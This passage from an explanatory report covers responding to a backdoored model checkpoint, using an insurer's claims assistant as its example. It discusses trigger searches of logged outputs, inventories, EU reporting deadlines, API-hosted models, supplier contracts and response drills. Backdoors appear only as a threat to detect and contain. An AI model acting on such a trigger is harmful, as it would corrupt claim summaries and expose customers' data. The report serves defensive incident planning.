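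Checking past outputs can be the largest job. Microsoft points out that an AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. If the claims assistant wrote 500 summaries a day for 60 days, the insurer has 30,000 to check. If the insurer knows the trigger, it can search the stored prompts for it and reread only the matching claims. Without the trigger, staff could run the old claims through a clean model and look for important differences between the new summaries and the originals, though two sound models will also differ in harmless ways.

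The insurer can do this only if it kept the original answers. As the Coalition for Secure AI notes, a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, so running the old prompts again doesn't recover what it wrote in March. The Coalition recommends logging each prompt and answer along with the model's name and version. The version lets the team separate the summaries that the compromised model wrote from the rest. Such logs are sensitive, since claims may describe injuries and illnesses. The Coalition therefore calls for privacy controls on prompt logs and for companies to decide at the design stage how long to keep data.

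The response team also needs a plan that says who may take the claims assistant offline, because a hash doesn't show who has that authority. In the Coalition's sample plan, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, legal staff advise, and the communications team is kept informed. If the inventory names an owner for each deployment, the team can find the engineer faster, provided the owner still works there.

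### What incident guidance says about inventories

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, lists a complete inventory of production models as the first preparation step. Each model should have an owner and a description of its data, risks and importance to the business. Elsewhere, the framework extends the inventory to datasets, prompts and software dependencies. To search for a bad checkpoint, a team would have to add the commit, file hashes and machines to these entries.

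The framework follows NIST's general incident guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), which groups incident response work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Coalition gives AI examples for each heading and puts inventories under "identify". It also expects companies to receive outside reports, including vendor alerts.

But none of its six sample playbooks covers a malicious checkpoint that somebody else has reported. Four concern attacks through prompts, an assistant's memory or the documents it looks up, and one concerns stolen cloud credentials. The remaining playbook covers scanning a dataset for unusual labels or shifts in its contents to detect poisoned training data. This could reveal unreported poisoning, but it doesn't help a team find the models it has already trained on a dataset named in a warning. The insurer would have to write that procedure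 itself.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain faults and incidents in "products with digital elements", a category that includes most software that connects to a device or network. A manufacturer has to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives these deadlines:

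- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The manufacturer files each report once, on a single EU platform. The report goes to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, according to a paragraph of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

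How this applies to a model inside a product is partly inferred. The Commission approved non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Commission may publish more on how the Act fits with the EU's separate AI Act.

The insurer supplies the support assistant to brokers who run it on their own servers. If the insurer sells it in the EU, the assistant is probably a product and the insurer its manufacturer. The base model is then a component, even though somebody else trained it. Orrick explains that a company isn't responsible for whether the free open-source components in its product comply, but that the product itself must comply in full. The insurer would therefore have to report an attack on the assistant that used a backdoor in the base model.

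The EU definition of an exploited vulnerability, reprinted by Springlex (2026), requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it", so a public warning about the model wouldn't be enough to start the 24-hour reporting deadline. If a broker's logs showed that somebody had used the trigger to access customers' data, the insurer would probably have that evidence. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* suggests considering a voluntary report when it is unclear how to classify an event.

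The base model's publisher knows the most about a compromised model but may have no such duty. Someone who sells weights separately could count as a manufacturer, because the Act's definition of a product includes software components sold on their own. But free open-source software that its publisher doesn't profit from generally isn't "placed on the market", so the publisher doesn't have a manufacturer's duties. It's unclear whether downloadable weights qualify as open-source software, because the Act's definition requires openly shared source code.

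The duty to report also covers products that a manufacturer sold before the rules began or no longer supports. However, Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and that the Act doesn't require searching all its old products. So a company that never checks its old releases for a bad checkpoint may never have anything to report. If it does check, it can use its inventory to quickly find the affected versions. It also needs sales records, because the national team that receives the report shares it with its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available.

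These rules wouldn't cover the insurer's claims assistant if only the insurer's staff used it, since the insurer doesn't supply it to anyone. Other deadlines could still apply. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the EU's DORA rules for financial institutions and the GDPR for breaches of personal data, and recommends asking a lawyer.

### Models reached through an API

When a company uses a provider's model through an API (a connection that lets the company's software send requests to the provider's), its inventory can list the service and model version but has no commit or hash to match. If the provider finds a backdoor in one of its models, the customer can't search for affected applications until the provider tells it which version has the backdoor.

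Public warning systems don't fill this gap. OpenAI, for instance, generally doesn't assign CVE identifiers to faults on its own servers. The EU's reporting rules also have limited reach. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, software that runs remotely and that users merely access isn't a product under the Act.

Remote processing that supports a product is an exception. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide, gives the test in three parts: the processing happens at a distance, the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. If the insurer gave brokers an app to install, and the app sent questions to a model that the insurer built and runs, the model would probably count as part of the product. If the app instead used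 another company's general-purpose model, that model would probably fail the third part of the test.

Even the version can be hard to record. A provider may offer a general model name that points to whichever version is current. An application's settings then contain only that name, so the inventory can't show which version answered a customer on 4 March. If the provider returns the exact version with each answer, the insurer should log it. Otherwise, the insurer should request a fixed version where the provider allows it.

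After a warning, the customer can stop calling the model, switch to another version or provider, replace its access keys and search its own logs. It can't copy the weights as evidence, scan them or check that the provider has fixed them. The Coalition for Secure AI holds the provider responsible for the soundness of the model and the security of the servers that run it. The customer is responsible for its own prompts and filters and for detecting incidents in its application. The Coalition also says contracts must define each party's role in an incident.

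Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, advice from a law firm to manufacturers, describes the kind of dispute that can follow without such terms. A supplier updates the model in an inspection tool on a production line, and the tool begins to miss defects. Without a record of the model, its data and its updates, the manufacturer may not be able to tell whether the cause was an attack or ordinary loss of accuracy. Foley recommends contract terms that would also help the insurer:

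- The supplier gives notice of material changes, such as retraining or a new component, before they reach production.
- It gives notice of compromised components, problems with data integrity and vulnerabilities in AI components.
- It passes the same duties on to its own suppliers, including the company that provides the underlying model.
- It preserves evidence, and the customer has audit and cooperation rights if inaccurate records contribute to a failure.
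- If it won't disclose a detail, it offers a substitute, such as a review by an independent security firm.

For a hosted model, the notice clause needs to be more specific. A loosely written clause would allow a notice like "We have resolved an issue affecting some models," which gives the insurer nothing to search for. A useful notice would include the exact model version, the regions, and the times at which the faulty version began and stopped answering requests, so that the insurer could check them against its logs. The contract should also set a deadline for the notice that leaves the insurer enough time to meet its own reporting deadlines.

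The duty to pass terms on is important because the insurer may use outside models without knowing it. For example, a document software supplier could add a summarizing feature that calls an outside model, and the insurer's inventory would list only the document software.

VentureBeat recommends adding AI terms at the next contract renewal and notes that asking for them costs nothing. Getting them is harder, because a small customer has little influence over a large model provider's standard terms. Foley adds that a supplier's own statements may not be enough evidence for a court or regulator, so a promise of accurate records is worth more if the contract also gives the customer the right to have someone else check them.

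### Do companies know where their models run?

Many organizations apparently can't tell where they use large language models. VentureBeat reports that 62% of the 500 security practitioners in a survey by Harness had no way to do so. The respondents were in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Harness sells software development and security tools, so it benefits from such a result. The finding also covers any use of these models, including employees pasting text into a chatbot. This makes the survey better evidence about rented models than about downloaded ones, because a company could have no idea what its staff do with chatbots and still have a good record of the checkpoints on its servers.

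The same article cites an IBM finding that incidents involving "shadow AI" (AI that staff use without approval) cost $670,000 more than comparable ones. VentureBeat links the extra cost to the difficulty of judging an incident's scope when nobody knows which models run where. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't show how much of the extra cost came from slow searches.

Even with a record for every system, a search could miss an affected one, because different tools can produce different records for the same software. In a test by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, also reported by VentureBeat, 21 vendors' tools produced 243 SBOMs for identical software, and the number of components they listed varied significantly.

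There is much less evidence on how quickly anyone can find an affected model. VentureBeat writes that preparation accounts for "the gap between hours and weeks" in responding to AI supply chain incidents, but gives no measurements. It also claims that documented provenance would "immediately" have shown which organizations had downloaded the malicious models that ReversingLabs found in early 2025. At best, such records would have let each organization check its own systems. The article's only response time is for Hugging Face, which removed the models from its site within 24 hours, and this doesn't show how quickly any user found a copy.

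Other published times are for different work. A US department spent 33,000 hours on its whole response to Log4j, and the time saved in the study by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues came from checking ordinary software.

A company can measure its own search time in a drill. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, as well as technical drills in which teams test containment and measure response times. The insurer could ask someone outside the response team to place a harmless model file on a known number of test systems. That person should rename one copy, quantize another and put a third on a laptop that isn't in the inventory. The team would receive a mock warning with a repository name, a commit and a hash. The organizer would then record when the team found the first and last copies, how many it missed and how many clean systems it flagged. Not telling the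 people who maintain the inventory would make the result more realistic, because they couldn't tidy up the records beforehand.
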